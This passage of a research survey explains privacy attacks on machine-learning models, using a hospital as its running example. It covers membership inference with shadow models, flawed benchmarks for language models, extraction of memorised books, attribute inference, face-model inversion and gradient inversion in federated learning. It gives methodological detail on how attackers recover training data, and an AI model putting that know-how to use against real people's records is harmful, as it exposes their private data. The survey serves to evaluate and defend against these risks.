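The first row shows a real risk for overfitted models. Even with a realistic cut-off and a base rate of 1%, the attack found 4% of members, and about 95% of the records it named were members. Against the less overfitted models, it found far fewer members and was right less often. Offline LiRA, the more practical version for an outsider, did worst. After transfer learning, its TPR and FPR were almost equal, as they would be for guessing.

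The FPR also varied widely across targets. Against the anti-overfitting models, it averaged 33 times the intended rate, with a standard deviation of 0.466%, about 14 times the average. This spread suggests that a few of the 256 targets, perhaps only one, produced most of the false alarms. An attacker could not tell in advance whether the hospital's model was one of them, although flagging thousands of records instead of dozens would be a clue. Using a shared standard deviation largely removed the problem.

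The precision figures are also uncertain, partly because the counts are small. After transfer learning, the attack flagged about 21 members for a typical target. With no false alarms, precision is 100%, but at a base rate of 1%, a single false alarm among the 25,000 non-members lowers it to less than 20%. This helps explain why the average precision of 49% had a standard deviation of 45 points. Measuring precision reliably at such a strict cut-off would require a much larger pool of non-members.

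At an FPR of 0.1%, the cut-offs carried over much better. On CIFAR-10, the precision at a base rate of 1% was 51% for standard models, 22% with anti-overfitting and 5% with transfer learning, almost the same as with cut-offs set on the target. Precision was low mainly because the base rate and TPR were low, and calibration errors added little. Against the anti-overfitting models, the cut-offs in a single set of 256 typically differed from their median by 7.5% at this FPR, compared with 27% at an FPR of 0.001%.

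Other studies also disagree about how well cut-offs carry over. *Is Difficulty Calibration All We Need?* (2024) proposes choosing the cut-off with a shadow model, but according to Jebreel and colleagues, it also found that such cut-offs transfer poorly to other datasets and network designs. Lassila and colleagues were more optimistic after testing graph neural networks, which classify linked items such as papers that cite each other. They found that the right cut-offs varied little across ten targets at FPRs of 1% and 0.1%, so an attacker could estimate them by treating some shadow models as practice targets. These FPRs are much less strict than 0.001%, which may partly explain the disagreement. Lassila and colleagues' tests did not support RMIA's shortcut, in which a cut-off of 0.98 should give an FPR of about 2%.

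### Do repeated runs flag the same records?

Suppose the hospital retrains its model on the same patients, and the outsider repeats the whole attack. If the first attack found patients who are inherently easy to expose, the second should flag mostly the same people.

Jebreel and colleagues repeated online LiRA on CIFAR-10 twelve times, changing only the random seeds. For each run, they listed the images that the attack correctly flagged in at least one model. At an FPR of 0.001%, two runs shared on average about half of the images that either listed. Of the 4,833 images on at least one list, only 367 (7.6%) were on all twelve. The overlap fell to 2.5% when they added four runs with different training settings, including one with another network design and one with transfer learning. At a looser FPR of 0.1%, the twelve-run overlap rose to 15.2%, but the lists together then covered 18,132 images.

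Requiring stronger evidence within each run did not make the runs agree on which images were vulnerable. The researchers kept only images that the attack correctly identified in at least 64 of the 128 models trained on them, with no false alarms. Across the twelve runs, 401 images met this standard at least once, but none met it every time. The researchers conclude that a record's vulnerability depends partly on chance events in training.

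The rankings varied less between runs than the lists did. The researchers ranked all 50,000 images by how far apart LiRA's scores were when models had and had not trained on them. The rankings from different runs had an average correlation of 0.83. For a fair comparison with the lists, they took the top 2.24% of each ranking, so that the number of images common to all twelve runs, 368, was almost the same as for the lists. Only 2,280 images appeared in any of these top groups, so the overlap was 16.1%, about twice that of the lists. Most of the disagreement came from images close to the boundary. An image in the top 1% of one run but not another was in the other run's top 3% about 70% of the time.

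Only 6 images were among the top 50 in all twelve runs, so a hospital that wants to protect its most exposed patients should protect a broad group from the top of the ranking instead of a short list from one run.

These results do not show that the hospital's current model is safe. Retraining changes the target as well as the attack, and a patient memorized by the current model is still exposed even if the next model would not memorize them. Wang and colleagues came closer to the outsider's position by keeping the target fixed and repeating only the attack. Different runs still flagged different members, mainly because each run split the shadow data differently.

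An attacker can therefore flag only the records that every run identifies as members. With each run set to an FPR of 10%, this raised the precision of LiRA and two other attacks above 95%, mostly within the first six runs. But Wang and colleagues used a base rate of 50%. A precision of 95% would fall to 68% at a base rate of 10%, and to 16% at 1%. With each run set to a stricter FPR of 0.1%, all runs of most attacks agreed on fewer than 10 members out of 15,000.

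Counting a member as exposed if any run flags them instead gives a higher estimate of the risk. At an FPR of 1% per run, three attacks each found about five times as many members this way as in a single run. The false alarms add up too, so this method is more useful to an owner looking for everyone who might be exposed than to an attacker looking for one reliable answer. It also takes a lot of computing time. Jebreel and colleagues needed about 29 hours to train one set of 256 shadow models for CIFAR-10, compared with about 7 minutes for the target model.

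### What an attacker can do with an uncertain answer

Low precision matters most when the attacker needs to prove something about a particular person. Jebreel and colleagues do not claim that low precision removes the risk, because an attacker can still investigate the flagged people further. At a base rate of 1%, investigating 100 people at random finds one member on average. Investigating 100 flagged people would find about 5 members for the less overfitted CIFAR-10 model and about 51 for the standard model. The flags help an attacker who can easily check each person by other means and doesn't mind being wrong most of the time.

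The attacker may also know something that raises the base rate. *Bayes-Nash Generative Privacy Against Membership Inference Attacks* (2024) models an attacker whose outside information gives them a better starting estimate for each person than the overall share of members. But in the paper's analysis, an attacker whose adjusted estimates are inconsistent with the true base rate does no better than one who uses that rate.

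If the outsider learns that the patient had a chest X-ray at the hospital while it was collecting data, and that the hospital used half of those X-rays for training, the base rate rises from 1% to 50%. A flag from the attack on the less overfitted model would then be right 84% of the time instead of 5%. Most of that certainty comes from what the outsider had already learned about the patient. The attack also flags only about one member in 200, so for most patients the outsider would learn almost nothing more from the model.

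## Do membership attacks work on large language models?

A large language model learns to predict the next token in a text. Its developer first trains it on billions or trillions of tokens, mostly from the web (pretraining), and then usually on smaller, more carefully chosen collections. An outsider might ask whether a model trained on a patient's post in a health forum, but *SoK: Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs are Rushing Nowhere* (Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, 2024) found that studies of pretraining increasingly have motives other than privacy. Authors want to know whether a developer used their books, and researchers want to know whether a model trained on the questions they use to test it.

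### Why shadow models are so expensive here

Training 256 shadow models for CIFAR-10 takes hours or days, but for a language model, each one requires another pretraining run. The Allen Institute for AI pretrained OLMo 2 1B, a small language model with a billion parameters, on 4 trillion tokens. Training 128 shadow models the same way would require processing 512 trillion tokens.

Finding shadow data is also a different problem for language models. Web text is plentiful, but a shadow model is most useful if its training text is similar to the target's without overlapping it. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, point out that developers tend to collect everything available on the web, so even independent collections overlap. They tried existing public models as substitutes for shadow models, but most worked poorly, and combining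 all of them did not help.

### Attacks that use only a few queries

Researchers therefore turned to scores that need no new pretraining. Most start from the text's loss, the average of −log *p* over its tokens, where *p* is the probability the model gives each correct token. In every row of the table, a lower score suggests membership.

| Attack | Score | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | The text's loss | Training lowers the loss on members |
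| Zlib | Loss divided by the text's size after compression with the program zlib | Repetitive text has a low loss anyway, but also compresses well |
| Min-K% | Average loss over only the least likely tokens, such as the bottom 20% | Training may change surprising tokens most |
| Neighborhood | Loss minus the average loss of slightly altered copies | Altered copies are about as hard to predict |
| Reference | Loss minus the loss under another model | Another model shows how hard the text is |

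Suppose a ten-token sentence has eight tokens with a loss of 1 and two rare ones with losses of 6 and 8. Its average loss is 2.2, and its Min-K% score at 20% is 7. If training on the sentence lowers the rare tokens' losses to 4 and 5, the average falls by only 0.5, while the Min-K% score falls by 2.5. The weakness of Min-K% is that an unusual name or a typing error also produces rare tokens, whether or not the model trained on the text.

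### How the early successes came undone

In 2023, two groups tested attacks of this kind on language models that others had already released. Nobody had set aside a random sample of non-members before training, so the researchers built their own test sets. They took members from sources that developers commonly used, and non-members from material in the same sources dated after the model's training data ended. WikiMIA, the best-known of these test sets, uses Wikipedia pages about events from before 2017 as members and pages from after the start of 2023 as non-members. The two groups reported AUCs of up to 0.88. Meeus and colleagues counted at least ten new attacks that researchers then tested on data collected this way.

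Duan and colleagues tested how much the dates contributed to attack scores. They attacked Pythia, a family of open models trained on the Pile, a public dataset whose creators had set aside a random test set. With that test set as non-members, no attack reached an AUC of 0.6 on any model, up to 12 billion parameters, except on computer code. On Wikipedia text, the best attack on the largest model scored 0.579. When they replaced the non-members with Wikipedia articles created from August 2023 onward, the same attack on the same model scored 0.796.

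Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, then showed that an attacker could do as well without the model. On the same kind of date-shifted Wikipedia data, they reached an AUC of 0.799 with a blind baseline, a method that guesses membership without using the target model. On WikiMIA, the best published attack caught 43.2% of members at an FPR of 5%. Das and colleagues caught 52.3% just by flagging pages whose latest mentioned date was before 2023. A bag-of-words classifier, which counts words and ignores their order, caught 94.7%. Blind baselines beat the best reported attack on all eight test sets in the paper, though some only narrowly.

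Removing such clues was difficult. Four researchers from the study by Meeus and colleagues had earlier built one of the first test sets from Project Gutenberg books. They had matched members and non-members by original publication date, between 1850 and 1910. A bag-of-words classifier still separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.997, because Project Gutenberg had changed the standard text it adds to each book. Cutting the first and last tenth of every book lowered the AUC only to 0.889.

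Filtering out non-members that overlap heavily with the training data caused a different problem. Non-members often share passages with the training data, such as quotations and stock phrases, which makes them harder to distinguish from members. On average, more than 30% of the seven-word sequences in the Pile's Wikipedia test pages also appear in its training data. When Duan and colleagues kept only non-members with an overlap of 20% or less, the Min-K% attack's AUC on medical papers rose from 0.512 to 0.792. Meeus and colleagues then got 0.783 on similarly filtered papers with a bag-of-words classifier that didn't use the model, because the filter had selected unusual papers.

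These tests could not measure whether the attacks extract anything from a model, because an attack could succeed by detecting a text's date or style. The same flaw has continued to appear. In *FiMMIA*, Emelyanov, Kudriashov and Fenogenova (2025) got an AUC of 0.999 on an updated version of WikiMIA without using the attacked model, while the best reported AUC was 0.998. On one set of photographs, their blind baseline scored 0.991, compared with 0.942 for the best attack.

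### Splitting the data by training order

If a developer shuffles the data before training and a copy of the model is saved partway through the first pass, the texts the copy was trained on are members and the remaining texts are non-members. Only chance separates the two groups, so they provide a fair test of membership attacks, even if the developer didn't intend one. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used this method in *CheckMIABench* on Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They took the copy saved at training step 97,000, just over 95% of the way through the first pass.

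Four blind baselines scored between 0.490 and 0.505, as expected on a random split. Six published attacks, including loss, zlib and Min-K%, scored between 0.487 and 0.513, and none was significantly better than guessing on any model. One attack identified 2.5% of members of the smallest model's training data at a false positive rate of 1%, but its advantage disappeared on larger models.

Duan and colleagues had suggested two reasons for such poor results. Pretraining usually makes about one pass over an enormous collection, so each text may leave little trace. Members and non-members also overlap so much that the distinction between them means less. A third possibility was that the traces exist but attacks without shadow models are too weak to find them.

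### The Hayes experiment: paying for the shadow models

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tested the third possibility by running LiRA, which compares the target with shadow models trained with and without each text. They pretrained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, similar to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Each model trained on a random half of a pool of up to 100 million examples of web text. The attacker knew the target's architecture and training recipe and drew shadow data from the same pool, so the results are a rough upper limit on what a weaker attacker could achieve.

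More shadow models helped at first. Against a 140-million-parameter model, going from 1 shadow model to 8 raised the AUC by 13.3%, and going from 8 to 64 raised it by 7.6%. Doubling the number from 128 to 256 added only 0.2%, so the researchers used 128 from then on. They also tried RMIA, which did better than LiRA with 4 shadow models (0.643 compared with 0.594) but worse with 64 (0.658 compared with 0.678).

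Each model in the main test trained for one pass over its data, with 20 tokens per parameter. This ratio is commonly used to get the best model from a fixed amount of computing.

| Parameters | AUC |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.592 |
| 85 million | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 0.683 |
| 302 million | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 0.553 |

LiRA did better than guessing at every model size, so pretraining leaves traces that attacks using less compute miss. But the AUC never reached 0.7, and it did not rise or fall steadily with size. The researchers had expected similar results at every size, because larger models were trained on more data. They suggest that small differences between training runs may explain part of the variation. When they trained every model on the same 8.3 million examples and repeated the experiment 16 times, larger models were consistently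 more vulnerable to the attack.

Repeating the training data raised the attack's AUC substantially. For a 44-million-parameter model, the AUC was 0.620 after one pass over the whole dataset and 0.744 after two passes over half of it, the same total amount of training. For the 140-million-parameter model, it rose from 0.573 after the first of ten passes to 0.797 after the last. (The 0.573 is lower than the figure in the table, probably because the learning rate was different.) The TPR at very low FPRs did not rise in the same way, and was sometimes lower after later passes. An attacker who needs to be confident about a particular text would therefore gain less from the repetition than the AUC suggests.

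Results for individual texts were also unstable. For many of the texts used to train the 140-million-parameter model, LiRA's chance of correctly flagging each one was close to 50%, and the result could change with the order of the training data. Longer texts and those seen near the end of training were more vulnerable to the attack.

Hayes and colleagues also looked at the 1,000 texts that the attack on this model scored as most likely to be members, and 713 were members. Half of the texts in the pool were members. If only 1% had been, the same scores would give a precision of about 2%.

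### OLMo-Detect: matching members and non-members

The models that Hayes and colleagues trained were small, and none went through the later stages of training that commercial models do. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) attacked finished OLMo 2 models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. The Allen Institute has published all of the models' training data, so the researchers could check exactly which texts were members. The study covered pretraining, mid-training (a shorter stage on higher-quality data) and post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions.

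They built the test set in four steps for each of nine kinds of data:

1. They collected possible non-members from the same source as the training data, using either held-out texts or texts that the developer had not selected.
2. They discarded any candidate if 20% or more of its 13-token sequences appeared in the training data. The remaining non-members had an average overlap of 5.3%.
3. Where the developer had selected texts by a quality score, they took non-members from just below the cut-off and members from just above it.
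4. They searched for a set of members with the same number of texts, almost the same total length and similar word frequencies, and with similar dates where these were available.

As a check, they trained a bag-of-words classifier on each kind of data. Its AUC averaged 0.50 and stayed between 0.48 and 0.52. This rules out the obvious clues that spoiled WikiMIA, although a more sophisticated classifier might find others.

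The researchers then tested 18 attacks, three of which learn from examples with known membership. Zlib, one of the oldest and simplest, had the best average AUC, at 0.68. The best of the three trained attacks also reached 0.68, but fell to 0.61 on a kind of data missing from its training examples. Larger models were slightly easier to attack, though the increase was small beyond 13 billion parameters. The average AUC of the attacks that needed no membership labels rose from 0.56 for the smallest model to 0.60 at 13 billion and 0.61 at 32 billion.

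The type of data mattered much more than model size. The table shows average AUCs for the more effective attacks, those that scored at least 0.60 overall:

| Data | AUC |
|---|---|
| Step-by-step solutions to school math problems | 0.90 |
| School math problems (the GSM8K collection) | 0.88 |
| Step-by-step solutions to competition math problems | 0.74 |
| General web pages | 0.62 |
| Posts from a math forum | 0.61 |
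| Web pages about math | 0.57 |
| Academic papers | 0.50 |

The first three come from collections that people built to train or test models on math. They averaged 0.86, compared with 0.59 for everything else. Mathematical content alone does not explain this, since forum posts and web pages about math scored much lower. Repetition does not explain it either, since general web pages in the test appeared nine times each in the training data, while the competition solutions appeared 1.5 times on average. The average of 0.68 therefore overstates the risk for ordinary text. It also understates how easily attacks can detect a developer's use of some well-known test questions. For example, on the newer OLMo 3 models, the five best attacks scored between 0.95 and 1.00 on GSM8K.

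Shi and colleagues then removed the matching by keeping the non-members and drawing members at random, controlling only the number and length of the texts. One attack's AUC changed by 0.42, and every attack's results changed significantly on at least three of the seven kinds of data. On web pages about math, the mismatch raised the AUC of the simple loss attack by 0.29 and lowered that of the zlib attack by 0.31. A flawed split can therefore make an attack look much better or much worse than it is.

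### An almost perfect reference model

The OLMo-Detect attacks used no shadow models, and Hayes and colleagues used them only against small models. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) gave the attacker an ideal comparison for a real model without pretraining it hundreds of times. They repeated the 50-billion-token mid-training stage of OLMo 2 1B, starting from the same saved model and using the same data in the same order as the developer, except for about 0.2% of the data, which they replaced with their own documents.

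The researchers chose the documents from 7,814 pairs, matched by source, length and how well the original model predicted them. A coin flip decided which document in each pair to insert. The developer's released model served as the comparison, because it had trained on the same data without those documents. The main results cover 4,832 pairs of papers, Wikipedia pages and forum posts that the model had not trained on before, and the researchers inserted the chosen document from each of these pairs once.

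Training on a document once raised the probability of its tokens by about 2% on average, compared with the document left out. In 85% of pairs, the inserted document gained more than its partner. The researchers measured how well an attacker could exploit this with four levels of access, using the difference in loss between the two models as the score wherever there was a reference:

| Reference model | AUC | Pairs needed to detect training on a collection |
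|---|---|---|
| None (best of several scores) | 0.566 | Not reported |
| The model as it was before this stage | 0.603 | 87 |
| A model trained on the developer's data in another order | 0.745 | 14 |
| The exact twin | 0.767 | 13 |

No real attacker would have the twin, but the third row is almost as good. An attacker could achieve that result by following a published training recipe, if the recipe and the data were complete enough to copy. For this stage, the shadow-model assumption therefore requires only one good imitation of the target model, and the exact order of the data hardly matters.

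Even comparison with the twin didn't reliably identify single documents. At an FPR of 1%, it caught 3.8% of members, or 8.8% with a score that accounted for how much the result varied from token to token. At 3.8%, precision would be 79% if half of the candidates were members, 17% if 5% were, and 0.8% if 0.2% were. Members were hard to identify because adding them to the training data also changed the model's predictions for similar documents. Predictions for physics and computer science papers on arXiv, a site for sharing research papers, improved almost twice as much from training on other arXiv papers as from training on the papers themselves. Someone who compared these papers with non-members of another type would mistake the effect of training on similar papers for evidence of membership.

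Short forum posts were a partial exception. With a separate cut-off for each type of document, the attack with the twin caught 52% of them at an FPR of 1%, but only 5.5% of full arXiv papers. These rates are rough because each cut-off was set using few non-members. An attacker would also need non-members of the same type to set the cut-offs, so the attack would still depend on suitable auxiliary data.

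Repetition made detection easier, as it had for Hayes and colleagues. The attack caught 6% of arXiv papers inserted once, 14% of those inserted twice, 41% after four insertions and 79% after eight. The last three figures each come from only about 100 pairs. The effect of insertion also faded during training, and documents inserted early in the stage had lost at least 79% of their initial effect by the end.

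Membership was much easier to detect from many documents together than from one. When the researchers compared the average score of 20 members with that of 20 non-members, the AUC was 0.990. A publisher with hundreds of articles can therefore detect membership more reliably than a patient with one forum post. But the publisher needs similar articles that the developer did not train on, because any other difference between the two groups does not average out as the collection grows.

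The AUC of 0.767 is higher than any Hayes and colleagues found after one pass, even though they used 128 shadow models. The two experiments differ in many ways, but one likely reason for the higher AUC is that the twin shared the target's starting point and 99.8% of its data, while each shadow model started afresh and trained on a different random half of the pool.

The best score without a reference, 0.566, is well below the 0.68 from OLMo-Detect. Banaei and colleagues, unlike OLMo-Detect, matched their pairs by difficulty. They argue that scores without a reference mostly measure how surprising a text is. The types of text also differ, and the OLMo-Detect average was only 0.59 outside the math collections.

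### Fine-tuned models are much easier to attack

The weak results of membership attacks on pretraining data don't carry over to a hospital that fine-tunes a language model on its own letters. The hospital would probably have thousands of letters instead of billions of web pages, and might train on each one several times.

Comparing attacks that use the same kind of reference shows the effect of the smaller dataset. Banaei and colleagues' second attacker compared the target's loss with that of the same model before mid-training, and got an AUC of 0.603. Ilić and colleagues made the equivalent comparison for models fine-tuned on 10,000 short texts and got an average AUC of 0.78. Their own attack, EZ-MIA, averaged 0.90. When they fine-tuned all of GPT-2's parameters on news articles, EZ-MIA identified 33.1% of members at an FPR of 0.1%.

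LoRA again made the attack much less successful. On a larger version of GPT-2, EZ-MIA identified 98.6% of members at an FPR of 1% after full fine-tuning, but 7.7% after fine-tuning with LoRA.

Models that also handle images give similar results. Emelyanov and colleagues fine-tuned their own copy of a model on known examples and used it to train a classifier that detects whether a model has trained on a given example. On random splits, the classifier's AUC was 0.962 against the same type of model and 0.658 against a model from a different family. A classifier trained on a third family scored 0.991 against the latter target. An attacker who doesn't know the target's type could therefore do very well or quite badly.

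### Getting the text itself out

Membership inference requires the attacker to have the text already. In verbatim extraction, the attacker tries to make the model reproduce text from its training data, usually by giving it the beginning of a passage. Hayes and colleagues tested whether texts that are vulnerable to membership inference are also easy to extract. They gave their 140-million-parameter model the first 50 tokens of each of the 1,000 texts with the highest LiRA scores and measured the probability that it would generate the next 50. Of these texts, 713 were in the training data. For the easiest of those 713 to extract, an attacker would need about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

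Success at membership inference did not correlate with success at extraction in the one small model tested. That model had made a single pass over its data, and almost nothing could be extracted from it, so the test could not show whether the two risks coincide in models that memorize more.

Larger models do memorize some texts. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) measured how much of several books an attacker could extract from models of different sizes. For *The Great Gatsby*, the share rose from about 1% for the smallest model to more than 20% for the largest, while none of the models had memorized much of *Orlando*. Counting only exact copies missed part of the risk. For one passage, the measured chance of an exact copy was zero, but the chance of a copy with at most five small edits was 86%.

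*Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports recovering two complete in-copyright novels, *1984* and the first Harry Potter book, almost word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a commercial model. The researchers usually made only one attempt per book, so they consider their results a loose lower bound on how much of those books the models had memorized. Both novels probably appear on the web in many copies and quotations, so their extraction is poor evidence about whether a model would reproduce a forum post that appears only once.

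## How much could the attacker have guessed without the model?

Suppose the outsider knows a patient's age, sex and neighborhood and wants to find out whether the patient smokes. An attack that uses the hospital's model is right for 72% of patients, which sounds like a serious leak. But smoking varies with age, sex and neighborhood, and someone who knew only those facts and some general health statistics might be right 70% of the time. The model has added two points:

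gain = success with the model − success without it = 72% − 70% = 2 points

The attackers with and without the model need the same auxiliary data, and the one without the model has to use it well. Richer data raises both success rates, so an attack can look stronger while the model contributes less. If the model raises an attacker's success rate from 50% to 60%, that attacker can still succeed less often than one with richer data, despite gaining much more from the model. Blind baselines, which don't use the model, apply the same idea to membership inference on text. Some privacy audits assume much richer data, with an attacker who already knows every training record but one.

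Detecting a small gain also requires a large test. With 1,000 patients, a score of 70% typically varies by about 1.4 points in either direction by chance, so a gain of two points could easily be luck.

A real gain does not prove that the patient's own record leaked, because the attacker may have learned only a general pattern from the model, such as a link between a certain operation and smoking. To check, a tester runs the same attack on patients whose records the hospital left out of the training data. If the attack is right for 72% of them too, the patient lost no privacy by being in the training data. If it is right for only 70%, the two-point gain came from the training records.

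### Attribute inference compared with filling in the blanks

Statisticians have long filled in a person's missing survey answers from the answers they did give, a method called imputation. Attribute inference has the same goal, but the attacker can also use a model trained on the person's record. In *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (2022), Jayaraman and Evans measured how much the model adds.

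One neural network predicted which of 100 surgical procedures a Texas hospital patient had, and another predicted whether a person in US census data earned more than $90,000. Each was trained on 50,000 records. The attacker knew everything in a training record except one field, and wanted to find the Hispanic patients in the hospital data and the Asian people in the census data.

The attacker without the model trained a separate network on their own complete records and used it to predict the missing field. The black-box attacker filled in each possible value, queried the target model, and noted its confidence in the correct answer to its own task. One attack combined the two sources by multiplying them:

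score = (probability from imputation) × (target's confidence in the correct answer)

Suppose imputation gives a patient a 30% chance of being Hispanic. The target model is 60% confident in the right procedure when the attacker enters "Hispanic" and 40% confident otherwise. Multiplying each probability by the matching confidence gives scores of 0.18 for "Hispanic" and 0.28 for "not Hispanic", so the attacker guesses "not Hispanic", the same guess they would have made from imputation alone.

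Always guessing the most common value was at least as accurate, on average, as three of the four black-box attacks in three out of four tests. But average accuracy is a poor measure of harm, because the sensitive value is often the rare one. Jayaraman and Evans therefore had each attacker pick the 100 records most likely to have the sensitive value from 10,000 training records, and measured precision, the share of those picks that did have it. Picking at random would give a precision of about 28% for the hospital data and 6% for the census data.

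They also designed a white-box attack. Using records whose ethnicity or race the attacker already knew, it finds the ten units inside the network whose activity is most closely linked to the sensitive value. It then scores each target record by how active those ten units are. The table shows results when a decision tree combined each attack with imputation:

| Data and number of records the attacker holds | Imputation alone | With black-box access | With white-box access | Gain from white-box access |
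|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital, 5,000 | 62% | 60% | 64% | 2 points |
| Hospital, 500 | 39% | 42% | 51% | 12 points |
| Hospital, 50 | 24% | 33% | 50% | 26 points |
| Census, 5,000 | 91% | 89% | 87% | −4 points |
| Census, 500 | 25% | 27% | 85% | 60 points |
| Census, 50 | 55% | 60% | 73% | 18 points |

An attacker with 5,000 suitable records gained nothing measurable from either black-box or white-box access to the model. When the attacker had few records, white-box access helped a great deal. Black-box access helped a little in that case, but most of those gains were within the margin of error. Without imputation, the black-box attack did no better than picking at random.

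The largest gains partly reflect a weak baseline. On the census data, imputation did much worse with 500 records than with 50, which suggests that the researchers' imputation network trained badly on 500. If an attacker with 500 records could get at least the 55% that imputation reached with 50, the model would add at most 30 points instead of 60. With 50 hospital records, imputation did worse than picking at random, so the gain there is closer to 22 points than 26.

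Access to the model also helped when the attacker's data was unsuitable. When the attacker's 5,000 hospital records came only from the smallest hospitals, where fewer patients were Hispanic, imputation had a precision of 44% and the white-box attack alone had 49%.

Some patients were more exposed than these averages suggest. In the hospital data, the white-box attack gave very high scores to about 76 patients whom imputation had rated unlikely to be Hispanic, and about 39 of them were Hispanic. An attacker using imputation alone would have missed those 39, but an attacker relying on the white-box scores would have wrongly identified the other half of the group as Hispanic.

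Jayaraman and Evans then checked whether the model had memorized these patients. They removed the 39 records and retrained the model, and about 23 of the 39 were still exposed. They also trained a model with differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much one record can affect the trained model. The white-box attack's precision was 49% for patients in the training data and 48% for patients outside it. The attack relied on patterns among Texas patients in general, so a patient could not have avoided it by withholding their record.

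Researchers disagree about whether to call this a privacy breach. Jayaraman and Evans cite the computer scientist Frank McSherry, who argues that learning general facts about a population is science. They accept this when the facts are already public, because anyone could make the same guess without the model. But they consider releasing the model a real risk when the facts are not public, since the person harmed by a correct guess doesn't care how the attacker made it. If a hospital holds most of the records of a rare disease, its model might be the only practical source of such facts.

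### Where a reconstructed face gets its realism

Model inversion has a similar problem, because a reconstruction can look convincing for reasons unrelated to the target. Besides the basic attack from random noise, Liu and colleagues tested a version that uses a collection of images. To reconstruct a chosen person's face from a face-recognition model, the attacker begins with other people's faces:

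1. The attacker trains a generative adversarial network (GAN) on the collection. One part of the GAN, the generator, turns a short list of random numbers into an image, and the other part tries to tell the generator's images from real ones. With practice, the generator learns to produce realistic faces.
2. The attacker feeds a list of numbers to the generator and shows the resulting face to the target model.
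3. They adjust the numbers, not the pixels, until the target is confident that the face belongs to the chosen person.

The generator rarely produces anything but plausible faces, and their sharp eyes and natural skin come from the public collection. The target model only helps the attacker choose among these faces. If the target model has learned little more than that the person has dark hair and glasses, the attacker still gets a sharp portrait of someone with those features.

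A tester therefore needs to score how much the portrait resembles the person rather than how sharp it is, for example by checking whether a separate face-recognition model matches it to the right person. To measure how much the attack depends on the public images, the tester can keep the target fixed and retrain the generator on less and less similar collections, such as faces from another country or photographs taken under different lighting. Liu and colleagues tested the easiest case, with shadow images from the target's own collection.

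### Gradient inversion in federated learning

In federated learning, several hospitals train one model without pooling their X-rays. A central server sends each hospital the current model. The hospital calculates how to change the model's parameters to reduce the error on its own images, and sends back only that update, called a gradient. The server combines the updates and repeats the process.

In gradient inversion, someone who sees an update tries to recover the images behind it. The usual attacker is the server itself, which follows the rules but keeps what it receives. It starts with a random image, calculates the gradient that this image would produce, and adjusts the image to reduce:

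mismatch = 1 − (similarity between the two gradients) + λ × (roughness of the image)

The similarity is the cosine of the angle between the gradients, which is 1 when they point the same way. The roughness term, weighted by λ, favors smooth images, and most photographs are smooth.

*Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens and colleagues, 2025) describes how the risk affected a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers trained a model to predict readmission after heart failure. Sweden's privacy regulator concluded that the shared updates might expose patient data, and the providers did not extend the project. Their model used tables of patient data, while most evidence about gradient inversion comes from images.

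Some versions of the attack use a generator, as in model inversion. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*, tested one of these by replacing the real gradient with random noise. The attack still produced pictures of the right kind of object, because the researchers had given it the correct label and a generator trained on ImageNet. The real gradient therefore made little visible difference. When they used the same generator against images from CIFAR-100, the results did not show the right kind of object.

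*Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) includes milder mismatches, such as a generator trained on one collection of car photographs and used against another. A tester needs intermediate cases like this to see how quickly an attack weakens as the public images become less similar to the private ones.

### Hidden assumptions about labels and batches

In *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2021) found two assumptions in a leading generator-free attack: the attacker knew the correct label of every private image, and the attack's code gave the attacker the private batch's normalization statistics.

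Those statistics matter because many image networks use batch normalization. During training, each normalization layer rescales its signals using their average and spread across the current batch, the group of images used for one update. An attacker who doesn't know these values calculates the wrong gradient even for the right image. *Do Gradient Inversion Attacks Make Federated Learning Unsafe?* (2022) likewise criticizes earlier attacks for assuming these statistics stay fixed, although they change during real training.

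Huang and colleagues withheld the statistics and let the attacker estimate them. The attack still recovered recognizable pictures from small CIFAR-10 images, though with some loss of detail, but its reconstruction of a single large ImageNet photograph was unrecognizable.

Valadi and colleagues later showed that the server can sometimes calculate the missing statistics exactly. Hospitals may share a running average that mixes 90% of the old value with 10% of the current batch's value. The server knows the old value because it sent it, so:

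batch average = 10 × new running average − 9 × old running average

If the running average moves from 2.0 to 2.3, the batch average was 10 × 2.3 − 9 × 2.0 = 5. The calculation is exact only if the hospital takes a single training step before replying, and it is impossible if the hospital keeps its running averages private.

Labels are easier to infer. For a single image, the attacker can calculate the label from the gradient of the network's last layer. The same method works for a batch if every image has a different label, but the attacker can't use it to count how many images share a label. Labels must repeat when a batch has more images than there are classes, as with 16 images and ten classes. If a hospital model sorts X-rays into "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia", labels repeat in any batch of three or more.

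### Which assumption matters most?

The table shows what happened when researchers removed four assumptions. The first two rows, from Huang and colleagues, use a distance between the original and recovered images, so a higher number means a less successful attack. The last two, from Guo and colleagues, use a similarity score, so a lower number means a less successful attack.

| Assumption | Images | Result with it | Result without it |
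|---|---|---|---|
| One image per batch | CIFAR-10 | Distance 0.19 | Distance 0.45 with 32 images |
| Known batch statistics | CIFAR-10, batches of 32 | Distance 0.45 | Distance 0.48 |
| No repeated labels | CIFAR-10, a batch of 4 | Similarity 0.74 | Similarity 0.41 if all four labels match |
| Known local training settings | CIFAR-100, batches of 16 | Similarity 0.53 | Similarity 0.35 |

The last row covers a more realistic form of federated learning, in which a hospital trains locally before replying. In this test, it made five passes over its data. To imitate this training, the server needs the hospital's settings, such as its learning rate. When the server instead treated the reply as a single gradient, the similarity fell to 0.13.

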